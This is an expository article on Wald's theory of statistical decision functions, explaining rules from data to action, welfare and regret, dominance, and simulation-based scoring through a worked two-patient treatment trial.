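# Wald's Statistical Decision Functions: Choosing a Rule from Data to Action, and Why the Full Set of Rules Is Hard to Search

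## What a statistical decision function is and where the idea came from

A statistical decision function is a rule that assigns an action to every possible data set. Its user chooses the rule before any data arrive. The mathematician Abraham Wald (1902–1950) built a general theory of such rules between 1939 and 1950. Statisticians and econometricians still use the theory to compare ways of acting on data.

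A small medical trial illustrates the idea. An existing treatment is known from long experience to cure half of the patients who receive it, while a new treatment cures an unknown share p. A planner, who chooses the treatment for future patients, will see two patients receive the new treatment and must then keep the old one or adopt the new one. One possible rule is to adopt the new treatment if both patients recover and keep the old one otherwise. The trial can end with zero, one or two recoveries, and the rule assigns an action to each outcome. That complete assignment is the statistical decision function. The statement "both patients recovered, so we adopted the treatment" is not a statistical decision function, because it doesn't specify what the planner would have done after a single recovery.

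Let Ψ be the sample space, the set of all data sets the planner could observe, and let C be the choice set, the set of all actions open to the planner. A statistical decision function, or rule for short, is a function c(·) from Ψ to C, so c(ψ) is the action the planner takes on seeing the data set ψ. The notation comes from the econometrician Charles Manski, whose *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019) argues at length for bringing Wald's theory back into economics. In the trial, Ψ contains the counts 0, 1 and 2, and C contains "keep" and "adopt". Two choices at each of three counts make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. One of them keeps the old treatment whatever happens, and another adopts the new treatment only if nobody recovers. Both are statistical decision functions, because the definition doesn't require a rule to be sensible. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical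 Research for Clinical Decisions*, notes that some researchers prefer the name "statistical treatment rule" when the actions are medical treatments.

### The probability terms

A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, which add up to one. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as a length, a formula replaces the list. In his 1941 lectures at the University of Notre Dame, published as *On the Principles of Statistical Inference* (1942), Wald gave the usual practical interpretation of probability, that an event with probability p will happen in roughly a share p of a long sequence of trials. He conceded that "long" and "roughly" are vague, but thought that applying any theory to real things involves some vagueness of this kind.

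A random sample is a group chosen from a population by chance alone, with every member equally likely to be chosen. If the two trial patients are a random sample from a large population, each recovers with probability p, independently of the other. The distribution of the number of recoveries is then (1 − p)² for none, 2p(1 − p) for one and p² for two. With p = 0.6, these are 0.16, 0.48 and 0.36.

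The expected value of a quantity is its average over the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. At p = 0.6, the expected number of recoveries is 0 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.48 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.2. If the trial were repeated many times, the average number of recoveries would approach 1.2, although no single trial can end with that number.

### Estimation and testing before 1939

When Wald took up statistics in 1938, the subject had two bodies of theory about the use of data. Harold Freeman, a former student of Wald's, describes them as closely related but separate in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008). The leading figures were R. A. Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, all then working in England.

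Estimation means choosing a value for an unknown quantity. Fisher's main method, maximum likelihood, picks the value that would have made the observed data most probable. If one of two patients recovers, it estimates the recovery probability p as 0.5; if both recover, it estimates p as 1, which is implausibly high.

Testing is the problem of deciding whether to reject a stated hypothesis, for instance that the new treatment is no better than the old. Neyman and Pearson distinguished between rejecting a true hypothesis (a Type I error) and failing to reject a false one (a Type II error). They proposed holding the probability of a Type I error at a chosen level, often 5 per cent, and then making Type II errors as rare as possible. In the two-patient trial, both patients recover a quarter of the time even if the new treatment is exactly as good as the old. A planner who insists on a 5 per cent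 level and does not randomize the decision can therefore never adopt the new treatment on this evidence.

Even by its own criteria, the testing theory often failed to single out one test. Wald's lectures give a simple example, testing the hypothesis that an unknown average is zero. A test that rejects only when the sample average is well above zero does better than a two-sided test if the true average is positive, and worse if it is negative. Neyman and Pearson added further principles for choosing between such tests. Wald reviewed these carefully before turning to what he saw as the larger gap, that many practical questions were neither estimation nor testing.

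His first example was a manufacturer who has to keep the quality of a product between two limits. From a sample, the manufacturer must judge whether quality is within the limits, below the lower one or above the upper one. An ordinary test does not fit because it has two possible answers and this problem has three. The manufacturer does not need a precise figure either. In another example, a researcher rejects the hypothesis that several unknown averages are all zero. The researcher will usually want to know which of them are not zero, and with ten averages there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answers.

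### One decision problem

Wald gave his answer in a 1939 article in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, "Contributions to the Theory of Statistical Estimation and Testing Hypotheses". The article covered only families of distributions fully described by a fixed number of unknown quantities. The 1941 lectures set out the same construction without that limit.

The statistician sorts all the probability distributions that might have produced the data into groups. Each group stands for the hypothesis that the true distribution is in it, and the task is to use the data to accept one of these hypotheses. If there are two groups, one holding the distributions that fit some claim and the other holding the rest, the task is a test. If every distribution has its own group, the task is estimation. If there are three groups, the task is the manufacturer's problem.

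To solve any of these problems, the statistician divides the sample space into non-overlapping regions, one for each hypothesis, and accepts the hypothesis whose region contains the observed data. Each possible data set therefore leads to exactly one hypothesis, so choosing the regions amounts to choosing a function from data sets to hypotheses. In the lectures, Wald named this function the statistical decision function. Later definitions replace the acceptance of hypotheses with actions of any kind. The definition in *Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005) also lets the rule assign probabilities to several actions, so that the planner may choose among them at random.

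The other half of the construction was a weight function, which assigned a number to each possible mistake according to how bad it would be. Wald also called this number the loss, and in industrial problems he expected people to state it in money. He wrote that how to set it was "not a mathematical nor statistical" question, because it depends on what the investigation is for. He then scored a rule by its expected loss, which he named its risk.

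The 1939 paper did more than bring two old problems together, because it also took into account how serious a mistake is. Neyman and Pearson's theory controlled only how often mistakes happen. Manski regards this as the basic difference between the two approaches: the more harm an error would do, the less often a planner should tolerate it. In the trial, keeping the old treatment is a mistake both when p is 0.51 and when p is 0.9, but it forgoes one cure per hundred patients in the first case and forty in the second. Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* that Wald meant his theory as a superior replacement for Neyman-Pearson testing in choices between two actions.

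Jacob Wolfowitz, Wald's student and later his closest collaborator, thought the 1939 article "probably Wald's most important single paper", a judgement that MacTutor's *Abraham Wald* repeats. Schneeweiss remarks that the article already contained nearly all the main concepts of the theory, though not always under their present names. They included the principle of choosing the rule with the smallest maximum risk over everything that might be true.

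### From the 1939 paper to the 1950 book

The war then interrupted Wald's work on the general theory. He joined the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which asked him to study a scheme for inspecting goods one item at a time. After each item, the inspector decides whether to accept the lot, reject it or inspect another item, so the sample size is not fixed beforehand. The results stayed secret until the war ended. Wald published them in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) and, more accessibly, in the book *Sequential Analysis* (1947).

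Wald also returned to the general theory in the *Annals of Mathematics* with *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945), whose title is his principle from 1939. By then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and Wald came to treat a statistical problem as a game between the statistician and nature. How much he owed to game theory is not settled. Schneeweiss thinks the 1944 book influenced the final shape of Wald's theory, though he points out that the main ideas were in print five years earlier. But von Neumann had published his first major paper on games in 1928, and Freeman reports disagreement over whether Wald's 1939 principle depended on it.

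Wald's long paper *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) covered samples of fixed size and item-by-item sampling in one theory. In much of it, he removed assumptions that he had needed in an earlier publication but now found too restrictive. One was compactness, a technical condition that, roughly speaking, stops the set of possible distributions from running off to infinity. Even a bell curve with known spread and completely unknown centre violates it. Another was that the loss changes smoothly as the truth changes. That ruled out the simplest way of treating a test as a decision, which is to count a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the hypothesis is that an average is exactly zero, the loss from accepting it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the average moves off zero. Wald dropped the smoothness assumption and greatly weakened the compactness one. He still proved, under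 rather weak conditions, that a rule with the smallest possible maximum risk exists.

The book *Statistical Decision Functions* followed in 1950 and brought the whole theory together. Wald died in a plane crash in India the same year.

### Judging a rule before the data

Throughout this work Wald judged a rule as a procedure, by how it would perform over all the data sets that might arise. In the trial, a cautious rule adopts the new treatment only if both patients recover, and a lenient rule adopts it if at least one does. If both patients recover, the two rules lead to the same action, so that result can't show which rule is better. The rules differ only when exactly one patient recovers. The planner can calculate how often each rule would err, for a given p, before the trial begins. If p is 0.4, so that the new treatment is worse, the cautious rule wrongly adopts it with probability 0.4²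 = 0.16 and the lenient rule with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If p is 0.6, the cautious rule wrongly keeps the old treatment with probability 0.64, and the lenient rule with probability 0.16.

The reasoning behind this is older than Wald's theory, and Neyman (1962), in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, dates it to the 1930s. The action is a function of random data, so it is random too. Its distribution follows from the distribution of the data, so one can ask how often a given rule will lead to error. Neyman considered the randomness of the action the decisive point. He recalled that many statisticians of the time had trouble with the notion of a random variable whose values were decisions and not numbers. Wald's lectures illustrate the idea by comparing the records of two statisticians who apply different tests to the same large collection of samples.

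Deciding what to believe after seeing one particular data set is a different problem. It requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the data come in. Sometimes the prior follows from a known natural process. In Neyman's example, a plant shows a dominant trait, and its parent was a self-fertilised hybrid. By Mendel's laws, the plant is purebred with probability 1/3 and a hybrid with probability 2/3. When self-fertilised, a hybrid produces offspring with the recessive trait a quarter of the time, and a purebred never does. If ten offspring all show the dominant trait, the probability that the plant is purebred rises from 1/3 to about 0.90. This probability applies to this particular plant given these ten offspring, and it does not depend on results that did not occur.

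No law of heredity provides a prior for the cure rate of a new drug. Bayesian statisticians use a prior that expresses their own degrees of belief. Wald doubted that such beliefs could be meaningfully quantified, and he thought practical problems seldom justified any prior. He held that without a prior, it makes sense to speak of the probability that a procedure will be right only before the sample is drawn. According to *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), the Bayesian treats the data as fixed and the unknown as random, whereas Wald treats the data as random and looks for a function.

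One may object that a planner who already has the data has no reason to care about data that never came. This objection has some force for a single decision when nobody had to commit to anything in advance, but much less when people write the rule down first and then apply it many times, as they do with inspection schemes and clinical guidelines. Neyman's own defence was that people can check the frequency of errors. He complained that those who proposed new measures of confidence never explained what verifiable difference using them would make.

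### Acting without estimating

So far, the planner has not needed to form a view about p, the cure rate. The rule "adopt if both patients recover" does not estimate p or test any hypothesis. It could be described as estimating p by the share of patients who recover and adopting the new treatment if the estimate is above 0.75, but the estimate is unnecessary because the count of recoveries already determines the action. Manski finds it striking that Wald's theory in general does not involve inference, and observes that the usual criteria for choosing among rules do not mention inference either.

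Wald had encountered the suggestion that every problem is basically an estimation problem. On this view, the manufacturer could estimate the quality of the product and act according to which of the three ranges the estimate falls in. Wald accepted this as one solution, but "by no means" the best by his standards. *Certified Decisions* (2025) argues that, outside special cases, the best rules in Wald's tradition rarely depend on the data through the results of conventional inference. In practice, most analysts still estimate or test first and act on the result.

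Wald's definition covers every function from data to action, so *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) fairly describes the theory as entirely general, provided that the expected values exist. This generality is hard to exploit because, outside small examples, there are far too many rules to compare one by one, and the best one may have no simple form.

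## Writing the problem down: actions, welfare, states and sampling distributions

Before comparing rules, a planner has to write down four things: the available actions, the unknown facts that matter, the value of each action under each version of those facts, and the probabilities of the possible data. Wald's theory takes these as given and cannot correct them, so a planner who gets one wrong can end up with a bad rule even if every later calculation is right.

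### The four ingredients

The planner begins with the choice set C, which circumstances usually fix. Neyman gives the example of a large organisation that buys goods in lots and inspects a random sample from each. Its choice set may contain only "accept the lot" and "reject the lot", or it may include more options. Manski (2024), in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, adds that the set should be realistic, containing options that may be available.

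A state of nature s is one full description of the unknown facts that matter, and the state space S is the set of all descriptions the planner considers possible. In Neyman's example, the unknown fact is the number of defective items in the lot. A lot of N items can contain anything from 0 to N defectives, so S has N + 1 states. A state can also be much more complicated than a single number. The econometrician Trygve Haavelmo took each state to be a probability distribution that might describe an economy.

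The choice of S is subjective, but it need not be arbitrary, because the planner can support it with established theory and earlier data. Wald used the class of possible distributions to express what the statistician knows in advance, so a statistician who knows less has to allow a larger class. Manski describes the state space as a list of "known unknowns", and the theory assumes that nothing outside the list can happen.

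After specifying C and S, the planner can specify the welfare function w(c, s), which is the value of action c if s is the true state. (Wald's loss is welfare with the sign reversed.) Choosing this function also requires judgement, but about values. One example in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* is the choice between monitoring a patient who may fall ill and treating the patient aggressively right away. Aggressive treatment may prevent the illness but can have side effects, so the planner can't compare the two options without deciding how bad the side effects are relative to the illness. Sometimes the planner doesn't know this because it depends on patients' preferences. The planner can then include those preferences in the state.

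In practice, people have to think about S and w together, since which unknown facts matter depends on what the planner values.

The last ingredient is the sampling distribution Q_s, which gives the probability of each data set in the sample space Ψ if s is the true state. The planner has much less freedom here, because Q_s follows from the state and the method of collecting the data. Suppose a lot of ten items contains three defectives, and an inspector draws two items at random. The probability that both are sound is 7/10 × 6/9, or about 0.47, if the inspector doesn't put the first item back, and 7/10 × 7/10 = 0.49 if the inspector does. Because the planner doesn't know which state is true, they must be able to do this calculation for every state in S.

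### The two-patient trial in full

In the two-patient trial, C contains "keep" and "adopt". The old treatment is known to cure half its patients, so the only unknown is the new treatment's success rate p. A planner who knows nothing about the new treatment has to allow every value of p, so S is the interval from 0 to 1. If the old treatment's success rate were unknown too, each state would be a pair of rates, which is how Manski sets up the general choice between two treatments.

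Let welfare be the share of future patients who recover. Then w(keep, p) = 0.5 and w(adopt, p) = p. Adopting is better if p is above 0.5 and worse if it is below.

This welfare function reflects judgements to count every cure equally, ignore costs and side effects, and leave out the two trial patients. Another planner might think the new treatment's side effects are as bad as losing five cures per hundred patients. That planner would write w(adopt, p) = p − 0.05 and would want to adopt only if p were above 0.55, but the probabilities of the data would stay the same.

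The planner could record only the number of recoveries, which gives three possible data sets. But a full record also shows which patient recovered, and then there are four. Ignoring the order may turn out to be harmless, but that needs an argument, so it is safer to start from the full record. If the patients recover independently, each with probability p, the four data sets have these probabilities:

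| Who recovers | Probability | If p = 0.4 | If p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither patient | (1 − p)² | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| First patient only | p(1 − p) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Second patient only | (1 − p)p | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Both patients | p² | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A deterministic rule picks one of the two actions for each of the four data sets, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 such rules.

| Rule | Neither recovers | First only | Second only | Both recover | In words |
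|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | keep | keep | keep | Always keep |
| 2 | keep | keep | keep | adopt | Adopt if both recover (the cautious rule) |
| 3 | keep | keep | adopt | keep | Adopt if only the second recovers |
| 4 | keep | keep | adopt | adopt | Adopt if the second recovers |
| 5 | keep | adopt | keep | keep | Adopt if only the first recovers |
| 6 | keep | adopt | keep | adopt | Adopt if the first recovers |
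| 7 | keep | adopt | adopt | keep | Adopt if exactly one recovers |
| 8 | keep | adopt | adopt | adopt | Adopt if at least one recovers (the lenient rule) |
| 9 | adopt | keep | keep | keep | Adopt if neither recovers |
| 10 | adopt | keep | keep | adopt | Adopt if both have the same result |
| 11 | adopt | keep | adopt | keep | Adopt if the first does not recover |
| 12 | adopt | keep | adopt | adopt | Adopt unless only the first recovers |
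| 13 | adopt | adopt | keep | keep | Adopt if the second does not recover |
| 14 | adopt | adopt | keep | adopt | Adopt unless only the second recovers |
| 15 | adopt | adopt | adopt | keep | Adopt unless both recover |
| 16 | adopt | adopt | adopt | adopt | Always adopt |

A planner who just counts recoveries can use only rules 1, 2, 7, 8, 9, 10, 15 and 16, which treat the two single-recovery results alike. The other eight use the order of the results, and four of them, rules 4, 6, 11 and 13, ignore one of the patients. The planner needs to score the rules before having grounds to reject any, including the several that look perverse. The table leaves out the infinitely many randomised rules, such as one that tosses a coin after a single recovery.

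### How the state connects data to welfare

The state s determines both the welfare w(c, s) of each action c and the probability of each data set, given by Q_s. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (Manski and Tetenov, 2023) treats the state space as an index of both the possible loss functions and the possible sampling distributions. The planner cares about the cure rate of future patients but sees only two trial patients. Those two patients are informative because the same p determines their chances of recovery and the value of adopting.

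Data are therefore informative only if Q_s varies with s. In the trial, the result "both recover" has probability 0.36 if p is 0.6 and 0.16 if p is 0.4, so it is some evidence for the higher rate. Exactly one recovery has the same probability in both states, so it doesn't help tell them apart, although it counts against more extreme values of p. Even informative data may make no difference to the decision. If the planner were sure that p was either 0.7 or 0.9, the trial would be pointless because adopting would be right in both cases.

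A coin toss is a data set whose distribution doesn't depend on p. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, includes such randomising devices among the sample data, so a randomised rule becomes an ordinary function of a larger data set. The coin carries no information about the treatments, but it can still help a planner who worries about the worst case, because it lets the planner avoid committing entirely to one action.

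### What data cannot rule out

Suppose that both patients recover. The planner can rule out only p = 0, because any higher p could produce this result. If p is 0.1, for example, it happens once in a hundred trials. Even if 600 of 1,000 patients recover, p could still be 0.5, although the probability of at least that many recoveries would then be less than one in a billion. Manski therefore writes that sample data "ordinarily" do not shrink the state space. The exceptions are states in which the observed data could not have occurred.

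Statisticians often narrow the list of possible states by computing a confidence set, a range of values from a procedure that captures the true value in, say, 95 per cent of samples. A planner could then act as if the true state had to lie in that range. Manski accepts that this may produce a good rule and make the calculations easier, but he insists on judging the rule over the full state space, because the range will miss the true state in some samples and the rule's performance in those samples counts too.

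More data make the sampling distributions easier to tell apart. With 100 patients, the probability that more than half recover is about 97 per cent if p is 0.6 and about 2 per cent if p is 0.4. A rule that adopts the treatment when a majority recovers will therefore usually choose the right action in both states, even though the list of possible states is unchanged.

Some uncertainty remains however large the sample gets. In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed studying this uncertainty separately, by asking what a researcher could learn from knowing the exact probability distribution of the data. No finite sample provides that knowledge, but larger samples come closer to it. Econometricians call the state point identified if only one state fits the distribution, and partially identified if several states fit but others do not. The same terms apply to a single unknown quantity, which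 is partially identified if the data and the assumptions confine it to a set that is smaller than its logical range but contains more than one value.

The ordinary two-patient trial is point identified, because anyone who knew the exact probability of each result could work out p. Now suppose the trial admits only patients under 65, while half of all future patients are older. The new treatment cures a share p of younger patients and a share q of older ones, and the old treatment cures half of each group. A state is now a pair (p, q), and the value of adopting the new treatment is (p + q)/2. The probabilities of the trial results still depend only on p, so they are the same in the states (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.9), but adopting is worth 0.4 in the first and 0.75 in the second. A planner who knew that p was 0.6 could say only that adopting is worth between 0.3 and 0.8, which may be more or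 less than the 0.5 from keeping the old treatment.

Wald's framework covers this case because it allows several states to share a sampling distribution, as Manski states explicitly. Each rule still has a definite expected welfare in each state. However, the planner can't hope to do as well, because recruiting a million more young patients would reveal nothing about q. To learn about q, the planner would need to recruit older patients or find a credible assumption that connects q to p.

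### Mistakes in the set-up

Many planners replace the state space S with something easier to handle. Manski calls the replacement a model space, the set of states that a model allows. It may be a small part of S, or lie entirely outside S if the model simplifies reality in ways that nobody believes are literally true. Wald's lectures include a test of whether an average is zero that is adequate if the observations follow a bell curve, but not if the statistician has to allow a much broader class of distributions.

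Manski shows how much a convenient model can matter, using data on young male offenders in Utah that he and Daniel Nagin analysed in 1998. Judges had sentenced 11 per cent of the offenders to confinement, and 23 per cent of those confined committed no new offence in the following two years. Of the 89 per cent who were not confined, 41 per cent committed no new offence. A planner has to choose between confining all such offenders and confining none. One convenient model assumes that the judges sentenced at random. Under that assumption the two groups are alike on average, so confining everyone would have a success rate of 23 per cent and confining no one would have a better rate of 41 per cent.

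Without that assumption, the data give no information about how the confined offenders would have behaved if free, or how the free ones would have behaved after confinement. Confining everyone could then have a success rate anywhere between about 3 and 92 per cent, and confining nobody anywhere between 36 and 47 per cent. At worst, confining everyone falls 45 percentage points short of the other policy, and confining nobody falls 55 points short. A planner who wants the smaller worst-case shortfall would therefore confine everyone, the opposite of the policy chosen under the model. Confinement comes out ahead because judges used it so rarely that its success rate could be almost anything, including very high, so this result is little evidence that it works. The data were the same in both analyses, so the earlier preference for leaving offenders free came from the assumption about the judges.

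A planner can reasonably use a model to find a rule, even a model known to be false, but it is a mistake to judge the rule only in the states that the model allows. Researchers who study "robust" decisions try to guard against errors in the model by adding states close to it. Manski regards this as compatible with Wald's theory if the enlarged set contains every state the planner thinks possible. He finds that published articles often don't say whether it does, and that the added states often relax the model's assumptions only modestly.

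A welfare function can go wrong by counting errors but ignoring their size, as the 0-or-1 losses that Wald allowed for in 1949 do. Similar thinking affects medical practice through a 1999 international guideline for drug trials, which Manski and Tetenov quote. It gives the conventional probability of a Type I error as 5 per cent or less and that of a Type II error as 10 to 20 per cent. The guideline permits other values in some cases, but these starting figures don't depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

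If all mistakes count equally in the two-patient trial, the cautious rule performs worst when p is barely above 0.5. It then wrongly keeps the old treatment almost three times in four, though the mistake does patients almost no harm.

The choice set may be too small. In the trial, "keep" and "adopt" leave out the option of giving the new treatment to only some future patients. Manski and Tetenov allow for this by letting the action be the fraction of people who receive one of the treatments. If a fraction z receives the new treatment, welfare is 0.5(1 − z) + pz. Suppose the planner must act before seeing any data. Keeping the old treatment falls 0.5 short of the best possible welfare if p is 1, and adopting the new one falls 0.5 short if p is 0. Giving each treatment to half the patients limits the shortfall to 0.25 in both cases. In Utah, confining 55 per cent of offenders would cut the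 worst-case shortfall from 45 points to about 25.

Splitting people like this may be illegal or unacceptable, because it treats people differently when the planner has no reason to distinguish between them. The planner is right to leave it out in that case, but not merely because the analysis began with a yes-or-no question. Adding a single "adopt for half" action to the trial would raise the number of deterministic rules from 16 to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

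Finally, Q_s may misdescribe the process that produced the data. The probability of two recoveries is p² only if the patients recover independently. Suppose they share a ward where conditions cause either both to recover or neither. Each patient still recovers with probability p, but the probability that both recover is now also p. If p is 0.4, the cautious rule wrongly adopts the new treatment with probability 0.4, rather than the 0.16 the planner calculated.

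A more common problem is that somebody chose who would receive the treatment. Haavelmo remarked in 1944 that economists are usually passive observers who do not control how their data arise, and the same is true of anyone working from hospital records. If doctors gave the new treatment to the healthiest patients, those patients recover with a probability r that is higher than p. The record "both recovered" looks the same as it would in a proper trial, so the planner has to find out how the patients came to receive the treatment. A planner who suspects selection can make r part of the state, with r determining the probabilities of the data and p determining welfare. With unlimited data, the planner would learn r, but would learn only that p is no higher than r. If r were below 0.5, the planner could safely keep the old treatment, but if it were above 0.5, either treatment could still be the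 better one.

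## Scoring a rule in every state

Once the problem is written down, the planner can calculate how well any rule would do on average if a particular state were true. Because the planner doesn't know which state is true, the rule's score is a curve made up of these averages, one for each state.

### Expected welfare and risk

Fix a rule c(·) and a state s. Each data set ψ leads to the action c(ψ), which is worth w(c(ψ), s). The expected welfare of the rule in state s is the average of this value over all data sets, weighted by their probabilities:

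E_s{w[c(ψ), s]} = ∫ w[c(ψ), s] dQ_s(ψ)

With finitely many data sets, as in the two-patient trial, the integral is a sum. The cautious rule adopts the new treatment only if both patients recover. If p is 0.6, this happens with probability 0.36, and adopting is worth 0.6. Otherwise the planner keeps the old treatment, which is worth 0.5. Expected welfare is 0.36 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.536.

Wald's risk is the same average, but of loss rather than welfare. The risk function gives a rule's risk in each state, so its curve is the expected welfare curve upside down. With the 0-or-1 loss that Wald allowed in 1949, risk is instead the probability of a wrong decision.

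### The formula for two actions

When there are only two actions, a and b, the calculation simplifies. Let R be the probability that the rule picks the worse action in state s. The planner then gets the larger of w(a, s) and w(b, s) with probability 1 − R and the smaller with probability R, so

expected welfare = larger value − R × |w(a, s) − w(b, s)|.

Regret is the best welfare attainable in the state minus the rule's expected welfare there. The larger value cancels, which leaves

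regret = R × |w(a, s) − w(b, s)|,

or the probability of a mistake times the welfare it costs. If the planner may split the population between two treatments, R becomes the average share of people who get the worse one.

Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, applies the formula to a hypothetical cancer. Patients live one year on average under the existing treatment. A new treatment will give them either a third of a year or five years, so there are two states and the curve consists of two numbers. A conventional test wrongly adopts the new treatment 5 per cent of the time in the bad state and wrongly rejects it 20 per cent of the time in the good one. Its regret is 0.05 × 2/3 = 1/30 of a year in the bad state and 0.20 × 4 = 4/5 of a year in the good state. The test errs more often in the state where each error loses more life. Swapping the two error probabilities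 would change the regrets to 2/15 and 1/5 of a year.

The formula also explains why regret tends to peak when one treatment is moderately better than the other. When the two are almost equally good, mistakes are frequent but do little harm, and when one is far better, a mistake would do more harm but a rule that uses the data sensibly rarely makes it. Manski reports an example with 145 patients on each of two treatments. The empirical success rule, which picks the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial, has its largest regret, about 0.01, when the true rates differ by about 0.03. At that difference, it picks the worse treatment about 35 per cent of the time. Choosing by a standard 5 per cent test has a largest regret of about 0.05, at a difference of about 0.08, where the test leads to the worse treatment about 60 per cent of the time.

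### Five rules for the two-patient trial

Let A(p) be the probability that a rule adopts the new treatment when its success rate is p. Expected welfare is 0.5 × (1 − A(p)) + p × A(p), or

0.5 + (p − 0.5)A(p).

To find A(p), the planner adds up the probabilities of the data sets that lead the rule to adopt the new treatment. As Manski explains in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, the same method works for a larger trial and for any known success rate of the old treatment in place of 0.5. The table gives each rule's expected welfare at five values of p, then its maximum regret.

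| Rule | A(p) | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, at p = 1 |
| Adopt if both recover (cautious) | p² | 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.5 | 0.641 | 1 | 0.110, near p = 0.77 |
| Adopt if the first recovers | p | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.5 | 0.688 | 1 | 0.0625, at p = 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Adopt if at least one recovers (lenient) | 2p − p² | 0.5 | 0.391 | 0.5 | 0.734 | 1 | 0.110, near p = 0.23 |
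| Always adopt | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5, at p = 0 |

The two rules that ignore the data do worst when the treatment they always choose is inferior by the widest margin. For the rule that follows the first patient, regret below p = 0.5 is (0.5 − p) × p. The two factors sum to 0.5, so their product is largest when both are 0.25, which gives a regret of 0.0625. Above p = 0.5, regret is (p − 0.5)(1 − p), and by the same argument, it peaks at p = 0.75.

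When p is below 0.5, the lenient rule's regret is (0.5 − p)(2p − p²). The slope of this expression is 1 − 5p + 3p², which is zero at p = (5 − √13)/6, or about 0.232, where regret peaks at about 0.110. When p is above 0.5, regret never exceeds 0.019, because the lenient rule rarely misses a good treatment. The cautious rule's regret at p equals the lenient rule's regret at 1 − p.

Following the first patient gives a smaller maximum regret than the cautious and lenient rules, even though it ignores the second patient. The cautious and lenient rules each make the same choice after every single recovery, which adds to their regret in the states where that choice is wrong. Following the first patient splits the single-recovery cases evenly. A planner who adopts after two recoveries and tosses a fair coin after one would get exactly the same curve, since p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p. A planner who may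 toss a coin therefore loses nothing by ignoring the order of the results. Without a coin, the order is useful as a substitute, since none of the eight deterministic rules that only count recoveries has a maximum regret below 0.110.

Following the second patient also gives A(p) = p. Rules with identical curves are "risk-equivalent", and Manski and Tetenov point out that a planner who judges rules by risk can keep any one of them and discard the rest without doing worse.

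### Dominance, and why the curves don't settle the choice

One rule dominates another if its expected welfare is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

Compare the cautious rule with the perverse rule that adopts only if neither patient recovers. The first adopts with probability p² and the second with probability (1 − p)². The difference in expected welfare is

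(p − 0.5)[p² − (1 − p)²] = 2(p − 0.5)².

This difference is zero at p = 0.5 and positive everywhere else, so the cautious rule dominates the perverse one. At p = 0.9 the two rules score 0.824 and 0.504. The planner can drop the perverse rule without judging which values of p are likely.

Manski and Tetenov show that when there are two actions and each rule gives everyone the same treatment for any given data, dominance depends only on the error probabilities. One rule dominates another if it errs no more often in any state and less often in at least one. Changing the size of the loss from an error doesn't affect dominance, as long as the better action in each state stays the same.

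However, changing which action is better in some states can change whether one rule dominates another. With the side effects from the earlier example, adopting is right only when p is above 0.55. Between 0.5 and 0.55, the cautious rule wrongly adopts slightly more often than the perverse rule, so it no longer dominates it. To beat the perverse rule in every state, a planner would need a more reluctant version that adopts with probability about 0.67 after two recoveries.

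Under the original welfare function, none of the five rules in the table dominates another. For every p strictly between 0 and 1, their adoption probabilities rise down the table, from 0 through p², p and 2p − p² to 1. Adopting more often helps if p is above 0.5 and hurts if it is below, so the ranking of the rules reverses at p = 0.5, where all five do equally well.

Never adopting is also admissible among all possible rules, because when p is 0.3, for example, any rule that sometimes adopts scores below the 0.5 that never adopting scores. Admissibility is therefore a weak reason to choose a rule.

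The curves usually cross. Manski quotes Thomas Ferguson's remark in a 1967 textbook that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". Choosing between admissible rules requires a further criterion that reduces each curve to one number, and there is no general agreement on which criterion to use.

### Scoring by simulation

In the trial, the planner can add up four probabilities by hand. With 100 patients there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, although counting recoveries reduces these to 101 cases. Many rules don't allow this shortcut, for instance one that fits a statistical model to the data and acts on the fitted values. For such rules, the planner can estimate expected welfare by Monte Carlo simulation, averaging over artificial data sets instead of computing the exact average.

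For two actions, the steps in a given state s are these:

1. Draw an artificial data set from Q_s.
2. Apply the rule and record whether it picks the worse action.
3. Repeat T times, and take the share of mistakes as an estimate of R.
4. Multiply by the welfare difference between the actions to estimate regret.

The standard error, which measures the typical size of the simulation error, is √(R(1 − R)/T) times the welfare difference. For the lenient rule at p = 0.25, R is 0.4375 and the welfare difference is 0.25. With 10,000 artificial trials, the standard error is about 0.0012, compared with a true regret of 0.109. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials. With more than two actions, the planner averages the simulated welfare itself, and the standard error is the standard deviation of that welfare divided by √T.

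Scoring a rule in one state therefore usually takes little computation. Finding the worst state is harder, because the planner has to repeat the simulation across the state space, which typically contains infinitely many states. The standard remedy is to score the rule on a finite grid of states and take the largest regret found. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, recommends this where the score varies smoothly from state to state.

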